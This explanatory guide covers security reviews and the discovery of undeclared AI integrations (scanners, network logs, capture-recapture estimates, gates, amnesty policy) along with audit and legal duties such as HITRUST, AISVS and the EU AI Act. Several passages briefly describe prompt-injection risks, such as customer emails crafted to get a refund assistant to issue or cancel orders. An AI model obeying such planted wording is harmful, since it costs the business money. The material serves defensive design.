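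Removing the refund tool lowers the application's risk score from 13 to 9, because the model then only gives advice and reads data. A bad refund is still possible, because the model could wrongly write in a draft that a customer is owed money and mislead the person who pays it. Human approval above $20 leaves the score at 13, because the model still decides on most refunds alone. None of the three designs protects other customers' order records, so all need the restriction on the lookup tool.

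### The decision

The reviewer approves the version with human approval above $20, for six months, on these conditions:

- The payment code limits automatic refunds to $20 each, one per order and $500 in any 24 hours. At the limit, it sends all requests to staff until the head of support switches automatic refunds back on.
- Code takes the amount and the card from the order record. The approval screen shows both, with the customer's original email.
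- The lookup tool returns only the sender's orders, and replies go only to the address stored with the order.
- All eight tests pass on the finished system before launch, and the team runs them again every month.
- The provider confirms in writing how long it keeps prompts and which other models may answer.

The reviewer accepts that the hash and the training data will stay unknown, because none of the limits relies on the model behaving well. The head of support accepts in writing that the shop could lose up to $500 in a day through automatic refunds. That figure doesn't include refunds that staff approve by mistake.

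The team must get another review before it changes the model, raises any limit, edits the prompt's refund rules, lets the assistant read attachments or lets it send replies without staff. The review also reopens if automatic refunds reach the limit twice in a month, or if the shop learns that customers are sharing wording that gets the assistant to issue refunds. AWS similarly counts new threat intelligence as a reason to revisit a threat model.

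The list should also include permission to cancel orders, because the shop's payment software automatically refunds every cancelled order in full. If the team had built the $20 limit into the refund tool instead of the payment code, someone could get a full refund on a $900 order by sending an email that caused the model to cancel it.

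## Finding and blocking undeclared integrations

The kitchen shop's team declared its assistant before building anything, but other teams may not have heard of the rule, or may not know that a supplier has added a model to a product they use. An undeclared integration, often called shadow AI, is an AI integration that is in use but missing from every review and register. To find one, an organisation has to compare its register with evidence that doesn't depend on anyone filling in a form. It can also block undeclared integrations with gates, which are checks that stop a build, release or connection until a condition is met, such as an approved declaration.

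### Dependency files

Developers list the third-party libraries they chose in a manifest file. When a package manager installs them, it can record the exact versions of those libraries and all their dependencies in a lockfile. A scanner reads these files and looks for names such as `openai` or `langchain`.

Researchers have independently measured how well common SBOM generators do this. *Mind the Gap* (Prado, Boinot and colleagues, 2026) tested three generators on 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects. *Beyond Compliance* (Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues, 2026) tested four generators on 200 projects in each of three languages. The table gives the share of known dependencies that each tool reported.

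| Tool | JavaScript, Prado and colleagues | JavaScript, Bhuiyan and colleagues | Rust, Prado and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syft | 43.8% | 40.0% | 100% |
| Trivy | 32.7% | 26.5% | 83.9% |
| cdxgen | 98.7–99.9% | Not tested | 99.3–100% |
| GitHub's generator | Not tested | 86.7% | Not tested |

Part of the shortfall may be deliberate, because tools differ in which dependencies they include in an SBOM, and Prado and colleagues also counted libraries used only during development. Still, an organisation that relied on Trivy for a JavaScript application could miss two thirds of the dependencies in its lockfile. Without a lockfile, Syft and Trivy produced an empty SBOM, from which a reviewer could wrongly conclude that the application contains no AI.

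Neither study measured AI libraries separately. AI libraries may be easier to find than the average library, since developers usually choose them directly instead of inheriting them from another library. But Bhuiyan and colleagues point out that Python code can use any library installed on the machine, even if no manifest lists it. A listed library may also be left over from code that a developer has since deleted.

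### Source code scans, with vet as an example

A source code scan looks for the call to the model. SafeDep's *Shadow AI in Code* explains how to do this with vet, the company's open-source scanner. For the recruiting application, the commands would be:

```bash
vet code scan --db code.db --app ./recruiting
vet code query --db code.db --tag ai
vet scan -D ./recruiting --code code.db --report-cdx sbom.json
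```

The `code scan` command parses the source files, works out which functions call which, and compares the calls with a list of signatures. Each signature identifies a known service by a pattern in the code, such as the function that sets up a connection to OpenAI. The `code query` command lists the matches tagged as AI, with the file and line number of each, so that a reviewer can check what data the application sends. The last command adds the same evidence to a CycloneDX SBOM.

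vet reads Go, Python, JavaScript and TypeScript. If the recruiting application were in Java, the scan would find nothing, however many models the application called. Volunteers maintain the signatures, and each release of vet contains a fixed set. A new provider therefore stays invisible until someone writes a signature and the organisation updates the tool.

The way a developer writes the call also matters. Both halves of this fragment send a CV to a model:

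```python
# Easy to find: a known library and a model name
from openai import OpenAI
OpenAI().responses.create(model="example-model", input=cv)

# Hard to find: a web request to an address kept in a setting
import os, requests
requests.post(os.environ["RANKING_URL"], json={"text": cv})
```

The web request contains no AI library, model name or provider address, and it looks the same as a request to a weather service. SafeDep says that vet also detects direct web requests to AI services, but its example shows a call to Anthropic's library. A scanner also can't match an address that isn't in the code. Trusera's *AI-BOM*, another open-source scanner, also searches settings files for providers' addresses and keys. It could find this request if the settings file is in the same repository and includes a provider that the scanner recognizes.

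Broader searches produce more false alarms. AIROM (2026), a third open-source scanner, found 185 AI components in its own source code, but 180 of them were samples for testing the scanner. It now hides components that only test files use. An experimental tool from Snyk (2025) builds an AI inventory for each repository and reports any that contain a chosen keyword, even as part of a longer word. It skips container images, so it can miss a model that a team added when packaging the application.

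*When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower test for downloaded models, looking for code that both imports a suitable library and calls a function that loads a model. Across 4,988 releases of 323 open-source projects, the study found that developers typically add models late in a project's life and keep adding more instead of replacing old ones. An organisation that scans only at launch would therefore miss many models.

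There seem to be few, if any, independent tests of the AI-specific scanners. An organisation can run its own by hiding known integrations of several kinds in test repositories. If the scanner finds 19 of 20 calls through a library but only 3 of 20 direct web requests, the security team knows it needs another way to find direct web requests.

### Network traffic, accounts and bills

An application that calls a hosted model must connect to it, however its code is written, and a firewall or proxy can log the connection. Encryption hides the content but usually leaves the server's name readable. According to *One task to rule them all* (2025), network providers generally classify traffic by these names. A newer standard, Encrypted Client Hello, hides the name too. An organisation can still see the name in traffic from its own servers by sending all outbound traffic through a proxy, which needs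 the name to make the connection.

The names help only if someone knows which ones belong to AI services. Canale and Soulis (2026) list several complications in *Detecting Shadow AI*: aggregators resell many companies' models from one address, relays offer a provider's models under an unrelated name, and some cloud platforms give each customer a different address. A log can also show that a server contacted a provider without showing which application on the server did so. A model that runs on the organisation's own hardware makes no outside connection.

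Many organisations send every model request through an internal gateway, a service that forwards it to the provider. The firewall then logs the gateway as the source of every request, whichever application made it. The gateway's log can identify the application if each one has its own credential.

Cloud accounts and bills can reveal integrations that the other sources miss. Trusera's scanner can query a live cloud account for enabled AI services, and an invoice may show spending by a program that nobody scanned. But several applications may share an account, so the bill may not show which one incurred the charge. *AI Trust OS* (2026) notes that developers also reach providers with personal or team API keys, which programs use as passwords. If a developer pays with their own card, the charge won't appear on the organisation's cloud bill, though it may appear in an expense claim.

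AI inside bought software is the hardest to find. When a vendor hosts the product, the customer has no source code to scan, and its logs show only connections to the vendor, which calls the model from its own servers. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) lists AI features in business platforms among the things that reduce an organisation's visibility. The customer can ask the vendor, or read its list of subprocessors, the companies that handle customers' data on its behalf. A model provider on that list is good evidence of an AI feature, even if the vendor's sales material never mentions one.

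### Developers' machines

Scripts and prototypes often start on a developer's laptop, where they don't appear in server logs or repository scans. Canale and Soulis built an open-source detector for Windows that checks installed programs, settings, running processes and network connections, but doesn't read prompts or file contents.

They argue that behaviour alone can't identify an agent. A coding agent connects to a remote service and runs commands, but so does a program installing ordinary libraries. To test this, they ran 12 artificial agents and nine harmless programs, three of which behaved exactly like agents but contacted services unrelated to AI. Two simple behavioural rules each flagged four of the harmless programs, including all three lookalikes. The detector, which also checks whether the remote service is a known AI provider, flagged none of the harmless programs and found all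 12 agents in most of its five runs.

That result makes the detector look better than it is, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge. They tested their own detector on one computer, corrected it after seeing some of the test cases, and scanned seconds after each agent started. When they scanned at 40 random moments for an agent that connects intermittently, the detector found it 15 times. It also missed an agent that ran for five seconds, one inside a virtual machine, and one that used an unknown relay. For some providers, it can identify a connection only in the first few minutes, so an hourly scan would usually miss an agent that stays connected.

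If a developer uses an agent on a laptop only to write code, the agent belongs in the threat model for the development environment, not the application's. Finding such an agent is most useful as a reason to ask whether a script on the laptop also does work for the live system.

The table compares what the five sources can find.

| Integration | Dependency files | Source scan | Outbound traffic | Accounts and bills | Developers' machines |
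|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, called through a library | Usually | Usually | Yes, if the address is known | If the organisation pays | While someone runs it there |
| Hosted model, called by a direct web request | No | If the code names the model or address | Yes, if the address is known | If the organisation pays | While someone runs it there |
| Any model behind an internal gateway | If the code uses an AI library | If the code uses an AI library or names a model | Only the gateway | Only the gateway's total, unless it divides the cost | Possibly, from settings |
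| Downloaded model on the organisation's server | The library that runs it | The call that loads it | Only the download | Perhaps the rented hardware | If a copy is there |
| AI feature in software the vendor hosts | No | No | Only the vendor's address | If the vendor charges separately | No |

### Reconciling the lists

To compare these findings with the register, the organisation needs to know which entries describe the same integration. One integration may appear as `cv-ranker` in the code scan, as a server number in the firewall records, and as "Recruiting assistant" in the register. The organisation can avoid most of the guesswork by giving each application one identifier and using it for the repository, server, credential and declaration.

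The details of each match still need to be compared. If the register lists an Anthropic model for the recruiting application but the firewall shows the application sending traffic to another provider, the declaration is out of date.

When a scan finds an undeclared integration, someone should first rule out false alarms such as test code, unused libraries and software the team never switched on. If the integration is real, the team has broken the rule. The owner then has to declare it, and a reviewer has to decide whether it can keep running until it is reviewed. A tool that summarises public job descriptions probably can, but one that can email applicants' records to any address should lose that ability the same day.

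When a declared integration doesn't appear in any scan, either the entry is out of date or the scans failed to detect it. The owner can usually settle this by demonstrating the feature. If it works, the security team should find out why every scan missed it, because other integrations may be going undetected for the same reason.

### Estimating what both sources missed

Some integrations will be missing from both the register and the scans. Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate the size of an animal population from two incomplete rounds of trapping. Software engineers have used the ecologists' method, capture-recapture, to estimate how many faults inspectors missed.

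Suppose a code scan finds 90 integrations, network logs reveal 80, and 60 appear in both. Together they have found 90 + 80 − 60 = 110. The network logs caught 60 of the 90 integrations in the code scan, or two thirds. If they also caught two thirds of all integrations, then 80 is two thirds of the total:

estimated total = 90 × 80 / 60 = 120

So about ten integrations are missing from both lists. The Chapman formula, a standard correction for small numbers, gives nearly the same answer:

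(90 + 1)(80 + 1) / (60 + 1) − 1 ≈ 119.8

*What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) gives the usual formula for the uncertainty. With these numbers, the 95% interval is about 111 to 128, so the sources may have missed between 1 and 18 integrations.

The calculation assumes that the two sources are independent, meaning that an integration found in the code scan is as likely as any other to appear in the network logs. In practice, a call to a well-known provider through its own library is easy to find in both sources, and an unusual relay is hard to find in either. This makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. The estimate can also be too high if the sources tend to reveal different integrations, because the overlap is then too small. *Estimating the number of entities with vacancies using administrative and online data* (2021) describes both kinds of dependence.

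False entries also inflate the estimate because they add to one list but never to the overlap. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) explains this effect for misidentified animals. The table shows how each problem affects the example.

| Problem | Code scan | Network logs | Both | Estimate | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 80 | 60 | 120 | 120 |
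| Neither source can find 30 integrations in bought software | 90 | 80 | 60 | 120 | 150 |
| The sources tend to find different applications | 90 | 80 | 50 | 144 | 120 |
| 15 of the code findings are only test files | 90 | 80 | 60 | 120 | 100 |
| Different names hide 10 of the matches | 90 | 80 | 50 | 144 | 120 |

The estimate doesn't show which row applies. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, found the same difficulty when using overlapping logs to count AI agents' actions. In one set of simulations, nominal 95% intervals contained the true count only 40% of the time when records were matched by their descriptions, compared with 95% when they were matched by exact identifiers. When the logs lost another fifth of the actions that the remaining record couldn't show, the intervals contained the true count only 19% of the time but were barely wider.

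For integrations, dependence between the sources probably matters most, because code scans and network logs miss several of the same kinds of integration. Once someone has removed false entries and matched the names, it is reasonable to treat 120 as a low estimate.

Auditing a random sample of applications gives a better check. An engineer goes through each application's code, settings and contracts with its team. Suppose the audit finds 20 integrations, 15 of which were already known from the scan and logs. If the scan and logs found 75% of integrations everywhere, the 110 they found imply a total of about 110 / 0.75 ≈ 147. With only 20 integrations in the audit, the true share could plausibly be from about 51% to 91%, which puts the total between roughly 120 and 216. The audit takes far more staff time than comparing two lists, but it can find integrations in bought software.

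### Gates, from the review form to the network

The first gate is the review form, which needs a direct question, such as whether the application calls, embeds or depends on an AI model, including one inside a bought product. The question catches teams that would declare an integration if asked, but it can't stop a team that wrongly answers "no" or never comes to a review. An approved form also produces a declaration number that later gates can check.

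Before a change is merged into the main code, a scanner can compare inventories of the AI components before and after it. AIROM can block a merge that adds a hosted model or a model file, but it ignores removals. It gives no verdict if the two inventories came from different versions of the scanner or its rules, since the difference might come from the tool. This check misses the same integrations as any source scan. It also lets through integrations that were already in the code when the organisation switched it on, so the organisation has to run a full scan first.

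A build-time scan examines the packaged application, including model files and libraries that aren't in the team's source code. Trusera's scanner can stop a build that breaks a policy file, for instance because it uses a blocked provider. But the finished package may identify an AI service only by a web address, or by the name of a setting that holds one. The scan also misses scripts that somebody copies to a server by hand, because they never go through a build.

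**Provider credentials.** A hosted model normally requires a valid key, however the developer wrote the code. Whoever runs the provider account can therefore withhold a key until the integration's declaration is approved, and give each application its own key. Developers can get around this with a personal key or one borrowed from another team. *AI Security Governance* recommends scanning code for AI services' keys, which would catch some of these workarounds. These controls don't cover downloaded models, which don't need a key.

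**Approved models in the cloud.** Microsoft's AI-1 control, rated "must have", requires formal approval of a model before production use. In Microsoft's example, an administrator lists approved publishers and model identifiers in Azure Policy and sets the effect to "Deny", which blocks Azure Machine Learning from deploying any other model. Microsoft advises testing the policy by trying to deploy both an approved and an unapproved model. The policy is still a preview feature. It checks only the model, so it doesn't block an undeclared application that deploys an approved one. It also has no effect on calls to providers outside Azure.

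**Outbound traffic.** *AI Security Governance* recommends blocking connections to unapproved AI services. A list of forbidden addresses will always miss some relays and new providers, so it is safer to let production servers reach only the addresses they need, with an internal gateway as the only route to hosted models. The hidden web request in the code fragment would then fail, even though no scanner recognised it. Somebody has to update the list of allowed addresses whenever an application needs a new payment service or data source. These restrictions also can't cover a vendor's servers, a model on the organisation's own hardware or a laptop on a home network.

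Restricted outbound traffic and centrally held credentials are the hardest gates to bypass, especially together. The merge and build gates rely on detecting AI in the code, so a developer can bypass them accidentally by writing an ordinary web request. The outbound restriction works without that detection. If the gateway also holds the provider keys and accepts requests only from registered applications, a developer would need both a personal key and another way out of the network, so an accidental bypass is unlikely.

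Downloaded models remain a weak point, so the organisation should keep the build gate and make servers fetch models only from an internal store. A declared application can also use its existing key for something new. The gateway can limit the key to the declared model, but it may not detect that the model now reads applicants' websites or can use a new tool. To catch those changes, the organisation still depends on code review and on the team reopening its declaration.

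Canale and Soulis oppose blocking in their own tool because it can push people towards personal devices, where the organisation sees even less. This is a strong objection to blocking staff chatbots, but a weaker one to blocking a production application, which can't easily move to a personal device. They also recommend a silent first phase to measure false alarms. Release gates need one too, because a gate that stops legitimate releases early on will probably accumulate a long list of exceptions.

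### Who signs, and how exceptions end

*AI Security Governance* makes development teams responsible for declaring AI, and a named AI security owner responsible for maintaining the inventory and reviewing new deployments. For systems in the highest risk tier, it also calls for leadership to accept the risk. Microsoft asks for security team review and business owner sign-off before production use, and for a separation of duties between developers, reviewers and the people who deploy the model.

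At the recruiting firm, the lead developer could confirm in writing that the facts are correct, and the security reviewer could confirm that the application meets the conditions. The head of recruitment would then accept the remaining risk, since that department benefits from the feature and can decide to do without it. If the security reviewer accepted the risk instead, the department would have little reason to ask for a safer design.

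Some undeclared integrations have no obvious owner because the developer has left or the team no longer exists. The security team can look for an owner by tracing the key, the server and the last person to change the code. If nobody claims the integration by a published deadline, the team can suspend its key, which will usually bring the owner forward, but it should first check that no customer depends on the integration.

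An exception lets an application run before it meets a requirement. AWS advises boards to give each exception an expiry date. Recording the date in a spreadsheet won't stop the application from running, but the organisation can enforce it by tying the exception to a key or firewall rule that expires that day. The owner should get a warning a month beforehand. Renewal should require a new reason and a more senior signature, so that it takes more effort than fixing the problem.

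Automatic expiry can also cause harm. If the recruiting application loses its model on the day applications close, recruiters have to read hundreds of CVs without it. The exception should therefore include a fallback for expiry, such as returning to manual ranking, and the team should test it while the exception is still in force.

### Amnesty or sanctions

*AI Security Governance* advises organisations that discover shadow AI not to punish people for it, because developers who expect trouble won't disclose it. The guide gives no data for this, but surveys suggest that staff often hide their use of AI. In a 2025 global study of 48,000 people, which Canale and Soulis cite, 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their organisation's policies and 61% had avoided revealing when they used it. *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, which reviews industry surveys, also reports that most employees use generative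 AI for work, often without explicit approval.

These surveys cover people's use of AI tools, so an organisation can't use them to work out how many of its applications contain an undeclared model. Some people may also hide their AI use because they worry about looking lazy or replaceable, not because they fear punishment, and an amnesty wouldn't change that.

Figures closer to applications come mostly from companies that sell detection tools. Trusera states that more than 60% of AI usage is undocumented but gives no source. Canale and Soulis cite another vendor's estimate that security programmes see roughly a third of their organisation's AI. They also cite IBM's 2025 study of organisations that had suffered a breach. A fifth of these organisations said shadow AI had been involved in a breach, and only 37% had a policy for managing AI or finding unapproved uses of it. The rates may be lower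 among organisations that haven't had a breach.

The case for sanctions starts with fairness. A team that declares its integration may wait weeks for a review, while a team that keeps quiet can launch at once. Suppose a review delays a launch by 30 days, and the organisation finds 60% of undeclared integrations. Under a permanent amnesty, a team that gets caught only has to do the review it skipped. Declaring costs 30 days, whereas keeping quiet costs an average of

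0.6 × 30 = 18 days

To remove the advantage, getting caught must cost something extra. If D is the review delay and p the chance of discovery, the extra cost has to be at least

D × (1 − p) / p

which here is 20 days. If the review takes three days instead of 30, two extra days are enough. If the review still takes 30 days but the organisation finds 90% of undeclared integrations, the figure is a little over three days. Real teams don't decide by formula, and many follow a rule simply because they think it is sensible. But the formula suggests that an organisation should shorten its reviews and improve its detection before it considers harsh penalties.

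Severe penalties also give people a reason to hide integrations better. A developer who fears dismissal may move a script to a personal account, where an attack on it could go unnoticed. Canale and Soulis cite a model of how organisations govern staff who use their own AI tools at work, in which prohibition left nearly as much risk as the baseline approach. That result comes from chosen parameters, not from observing workplaces.

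A temporary amnesty seems the best compromise. For perhaps 90 days, anyone could declare an existing integration without disciplinary consequences. After that, a team found with an undeclared integration would have to complete the review before its next release, which would discourage concealment without singling out a developer. The organisation would reserve personal sanctions for deliberate deception, such as a false answer on the form or a relay set up to escape a block. A team whose vendor switched on an AI feature without telling anyone should face neither a delayed release nor personal sanctions.

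No field study seems to have compared amnesty with sanctions for AI integrations. A large organisation could gather some evidence by starting the amnesty in half its departments and scanning every department before and after. A better measure than the number of declarations would be the share of integrations found by the scans that were already in the register. If scans find 40 integrations in a department and 34 of them were already in the register, the share is 85%. The number of declarations is a poor measure because it also rises when teams build more AI.

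## What auditors, customers and laws require

A complete register also helps an organisation answer auditors, customers and regulators who ask which models an application uses. The consequences of having no answer depend on who asks. An organisation can ignore voluntary guidance without penalty, but it can lose a certificate if it fails an auditor's tests, lose a contract if it breaks a promise to a customer, and be fined if it breaks a law.

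### Voluntary guidance

The G7's list of elements for an AI bill of materials and the general SBOM guidance from CISA and its partners are both voluntary. CISA advises buyers to request SBOMs that meet its minimum elements, including for AI software, but those elements create no new requirements. If a supplier refuses, the customer can only negotiate or buy elsewhere. ETSI's European standard for AI security, which builds on a UK code of practice, is binding only if a contract or a law refers to it.

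According to the law firm Morgan Lewis' briefing *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), voluntary guidance often ends up in procurement rules and security questionnaires. It may also affect the standard of care, the caution a court would expect of a sensible company. If applicants sued the recruiting firm over leaked CVs, their lawyers could argue that a careful firm would have kept a list of its models. The briefing cites no case in which a court accepted such an argument.

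OWASP's Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS) 1.0 lists 191 requirements that engineers and auditors can test. One is "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." Level 1 is for every AI application, Level 2 for systems that handle personal data or face customers, and Level 3 for critical infrastructure and similar uses. The recruiting application would need Level 2.

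The AISVS chapters most relevant to a declaration cover model changes, the model supply chain, agents, and MCP. Beard, in *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, reports that the agent chapter calls for human approval of high-impact actions and a way to stop the agent. The MCP chapter calls for a list of permitted servers and for screening their responses for injected instructions. An auditor can test these controls only on the agents and tools that somebody has disclosed.

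AISVS doesn't define a method for risk assessment. A team still needs a threat model, because it could pass the AISVS tests on its email tool without asking whether the model needs email.

OWASP suggests that buyers cite AISVS requirements when they evaluate vendors, and a buyer can make them binding by writing them into the contract. The contract should give the version as well as the number, as in "v1.0-C9.4.3", because OWASP treats a number without a version as a reference to the latest edition, where that number may belong to a different requirement.

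### How HITRUST's assessors test a threat model

HITRUST offers its AI security certificate to organisations that deploy AI systems, but not to those that only use somebody else's. The recruiting firm qualifies because its own software calls the model. To get the certificate, the firm has to add the AI requirements to one of HITRUST's general security assessments, because the model's security also depends on the servers and software around it.

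The number of AI requirements ranges from 27 for a rule-based system to 44 for generative AI that handles confidential data. All 44 would apply to the recruiting firm, because its LLM retrieves confidential CVs. The smallest general assessment adds 44 requirements and the next smallest adds 182, so an outside assessor would examine 88 or 226 in total. The certificate lasts one year with either of these assessments, or two years with the most extensive one.

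Several of the requirements overlap with a declaration. HITRUST requires an inventory of deployed AI systems that gives each system's platform, model names and versions, owner, risk category and AI providers. A second inventory covers data used for training, fine-tuning and retrieval, including each dataset's origin and sensitivity. The CV database clearly belongs in this second inventory, though its place in the G7 list is uncertain.

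Besides keeping a threat register, the organisation has to evaluate the system's exposure to those threats, identify existing countermeasures and decide whether it needs more. HITRUST has assessors examine this work at five levels:

| Level | What the assessor examines | Possible evidence at the recruiting firm |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Whether a policy covers every part of the requirement | A rule that every AI integration needs a threat model |
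| Procedure | How staff carry out the policy | The review template and instructions for using it |
| Implemented | Whether staff did the work, using a sample where possible | The threat model from before the current LLM went live |
| Measured | Figures on how well the process works | The share of security incidents that led to no threat modelling |
| Managed | How the organisation deals with problems it finds | Records of overdue threat models and who completed them |

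The policy doesn't have to be in writing, although HITRUST's scoring rules determine how much credit an unwritten one earns.

The suggested test of the threat register has a weakness. HITRUST proposes that the assessor take a sample from the register to confirm that the organisation has identified all its AI threats. But a sample from the register can contain only threats that somebody entered. Suppose an organisation has 30 applications that use AI and has left three of them out. An assessor who samples from the register will never pick one of the three, however large the sample. If the assessor instead picks ten at random from a full list of the 30, the chance of including at least one of the missing three is

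1 − (20/30 × 19/29 × 18/28) ≈ 72%

HITRUST presents its tests as examples, so an assessor can start from cloud bills or network logs. An organisation that wants to find what it failed to declare could ask the assessor to do this.

If the recruiting firm's model provider has HITRUST results, the firm can rely on them for the 25 of the 44 requirements that HITRUST counts as at least partly transferable. Identifying threats isn't one of these, so the provider and the customer must each do it for their own systems. The provider doesn't know, for example, that strangers write the documents the firm's model reads.

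An organisation can also earn the HITRUST certificate without fully meeting every requirement, so a customer can't conclude from the certificate alone that the recruiting firm modelled the threats to its LLM. The customer should ask which applications the assessment covered and how the firm scored on threat modelling.

Other audit schemes put more of the work on AI customers. In *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026), the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, explains how to apply its AI Controls Matrix. The matrix requires AI providers to have an independent assessment at least once a year. Their customers should read the results, look for gaps that affect their own use, and document how they have configured the AI services. Customers can do this only for providers they know about, so they would miss an AI feature hidden in software they bought.

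ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for how an organisation manages AI. Beard, of the assurance company LRQA, warns that governance documents alone don't prove that the controls work. LRQA benefits from this argument because it sells security testing, but the argument is correct. An auditor could find nothing wrong with the recruiting firm's AI policy while the email tool sends messages without approval.

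### What customers can put in a contract

Morgan Lewis suggests that buyers ask suppliers about the models' identity and source, any third-party components, the datasets, and known performance limits. For riskier uses, it recommends considering a duty to update the AI bill of materials when a model, dataset or other component changes. Friedman and Leiserson's sample clause requires less, because the supplier keeps the inventory and only has to answer questions from it.

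A buyer that holds the records itself can search them within minutes when somebody discovers a tampered model. But the records may be out of date, and the buyer needs staff who can process them. For a small buyer, a right to prompt answers is probably more useful. A clause for the recruiting firm's other software suppliers might read:

> The supplier will name every AI model the product contains or calls, and state what customer data each one receives. It will give 30 days' notice before adding or replacing a model, or as much notice as its own provider allows. It will supply the current list within five working days of a request. If the supplier adds a model without notice, the customer may end the contract without charge.

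The exception in the second sentence matters because a supplier can't promise more notice than it receives, which may be very little for a preview model. Under the last sentence, the customer has a remedy without having to prove that the new model caused harm. The customer still has no direct claim against the model's provider, whose contract is with the supplier.

The US government buys a lot of software, but it has relaxed its general rules for buying it. In January 2026 the Office of Management and Budget withdrew memoranda that had required agencies to obtain suppliers' statements about secure development. Each agency now decides what to ask for based on risk, so one may request an SBOM for a product that another buys without one. But cloud services certified under FedRAMP must tell their federal customers about certain AI changes.

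### US laws on particular products

Some US rules on SBOMs are binding. Since March 2023, manufacturers applying to sell certain software-based medical devices have had to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an SBOM that covers commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components. The FDA may refuse to accept an application if the SBOM is deficient, and the manufacturer can't sell the device without the FDA's decision. But as in CISA's guidance, an ordinary SBOM can list a component without identifying it as an AI model.

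The Commerce Department chose a lighter requirement for internet-connected vehicles. Its proposed rule would have made companies submit a bill of materials every year. After companies objected that the information was sensitive, the final rule of 2025 required them only to certify that they had investigated their supply chains and to keep evidence, which may be an SBOM, that the department can request. The rule concerns links to China and Russia, not AI. But under this rule or a similar one for AI components, an incomplete record could go unnoticed for years because nobody asked to see it.

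### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places its strictest documentation duties on providers of high-risk AI systems, which include systems used in employment. The recruiting firm's CV ranker would probably count as high-risk, and the firm would be its provider because it built the application. The kitchen shop's refund assistant probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

The duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as the CV ranker. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028. The amendment itself, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives the same dates.

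The provider writes the technical documentation for national authorities and notified bodies, the organisations appointed to check products against EU law. Hogan Lovells' *Technical documentation obligations for AI providers drafting manuals* describes it as a key component of the conformity assessment, which checks that a system meets the AI Act's requirements. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents, many of which a team will already have after a good architecture review.

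| Annex IV asks for | What the recruiting firm has from its reviews | What it would need to add |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained systems and tools from third parties, and how the provider integrated them | The model's name, version and host | Any changes the firm made to the model |
| The architecture, including how software components feed into each other | The data flow diagram | The computing resources used for development and testing |
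| Key design choices, with reasons and assumptions | The review board's decision and its reasons | Choices the team made outside the review |
| Human oversight measures | The step where a recruiter approves each email | An assessment of how well recruiters can interpret the scores |
| Cybersecurity measures | The mitigations in the threat model | Little, if the threat model is current |
| Risks to fundamental rights, and accuracy for particular groups | Biased rankings, if the team listed them as a threat | Test results for those groups |
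| Test reports, dated and signed | Results of the security tests | Signatures, and reports on accuracy |
| Changes over the system's life | The reopened declarations | Changes that nobody declared |

The firm has to disclose the LLM to answer the first item honestly, because describing the CV ranker as ordinary code would leave out information that Annex IV expressly requires. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form, which the Commission has to create.

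The Act could also help a customer of a hosted model obtain facts that it usually has to record as "unknown". Under the amended Article 25, the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its AI model must have a written agreement specifying the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. The recruiting firm could use this to ask its model supplier for information about training or testing, but it couldn't insist on facts it doesn't need for compliance. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose AI model, so a firm that downloads an open-weight LLM may need an agreement with a publisher it has never contacted. A publisher with thousands of users probably couldn't negotiate with each of them, though standard licence terms might be enough.

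Systems already in use on the relevant date are exempt from the new duties unless their design changes significantly afterwards. If the recruiting firm launches its ranker in November 2027 and doesn't change the design, it may never have to write the documentation. The amended article gives no examples of a significant change, so a firm that replaces its LLM or lets the model send email can't be sure it will keep the exemption. Dated declarations would help the firm prove what the design was in December 2027 and what has changed since. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

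Since 2 August 2026, the Act has required that people know when they are interacting with an AI system, and this duty covers many systems that aren't high-risk. If the recruiting firm added a chatbot for applicants, it would have to make sure they knew they were talking to an AI system. The firm could easily overlook this duty if a vendor added the chatbot to existing software and nobody declared it.

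### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Parliament and Council's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers hardware and software products with digital elements, whether or not they use AI. Most of it applies from 11 December 2027 (EU Monitor, *Cyber Resilience Act*, 2024). The Act covers a product and its "remote data processing solutions", but Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that providing a service remotely is different from supplying a software product. The recruiting firm's internal web application is therefore probably outside the Act. If the firm sold a CV-ranking program for customers to install, the Act would cover it.

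The manufacturer of such a program has to assess its cybersecurity risks. According to DLA Piper's *Cyber Resilience Act*, the assessment must inform the product's design, development and maintenance, and the technical documentation must reflect it. The European Commission's draft guidance apparently adds detail on threat scenarios, foreseeable misuse, mitigations and third-party components. A good threat model contains most of this, so the manufacturer could base the assessment on it.

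The manufacturer must also draw up an SBOM that documents the "components contained in" the product in a common machine-readable format, according to cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide. *SBOMs Under Pressure* (Trent, 2026) explains that the SBOM must cover at least the top-level dependencies, meaning the components the product uses directly. Market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale, can obtain it with a reasoned request, but manufacturers have no general duty to publish it.

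How much an SBOM shows about a product's use of AI depends on where the model runs. If the installer includes a model file, the manufacturer has good reason to list it as a component. If the program calls a hosted model, the SBOM might list only the provider's software library, because the product doesn't contain the model.

The risk assessment may fill this gap. *The new CRA guidance in practice*, by the security consultancy SCHUTZWERK, distinguishes a manufacturer's own cloud service, which is likely to be part of the product, from another company's general storage service, which is a dependency that the manufacturer must still investigate in proportion to the risk. By analogy, the server on which the recruiting firm assembles prompts would be part of its program, and the LLM that Anthropic hosts would be a dependency. An authority might classify a hosted model differently, but a manufacturer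 would find it hard to defend leaving the model out of both its SBOM and its risk assessment.

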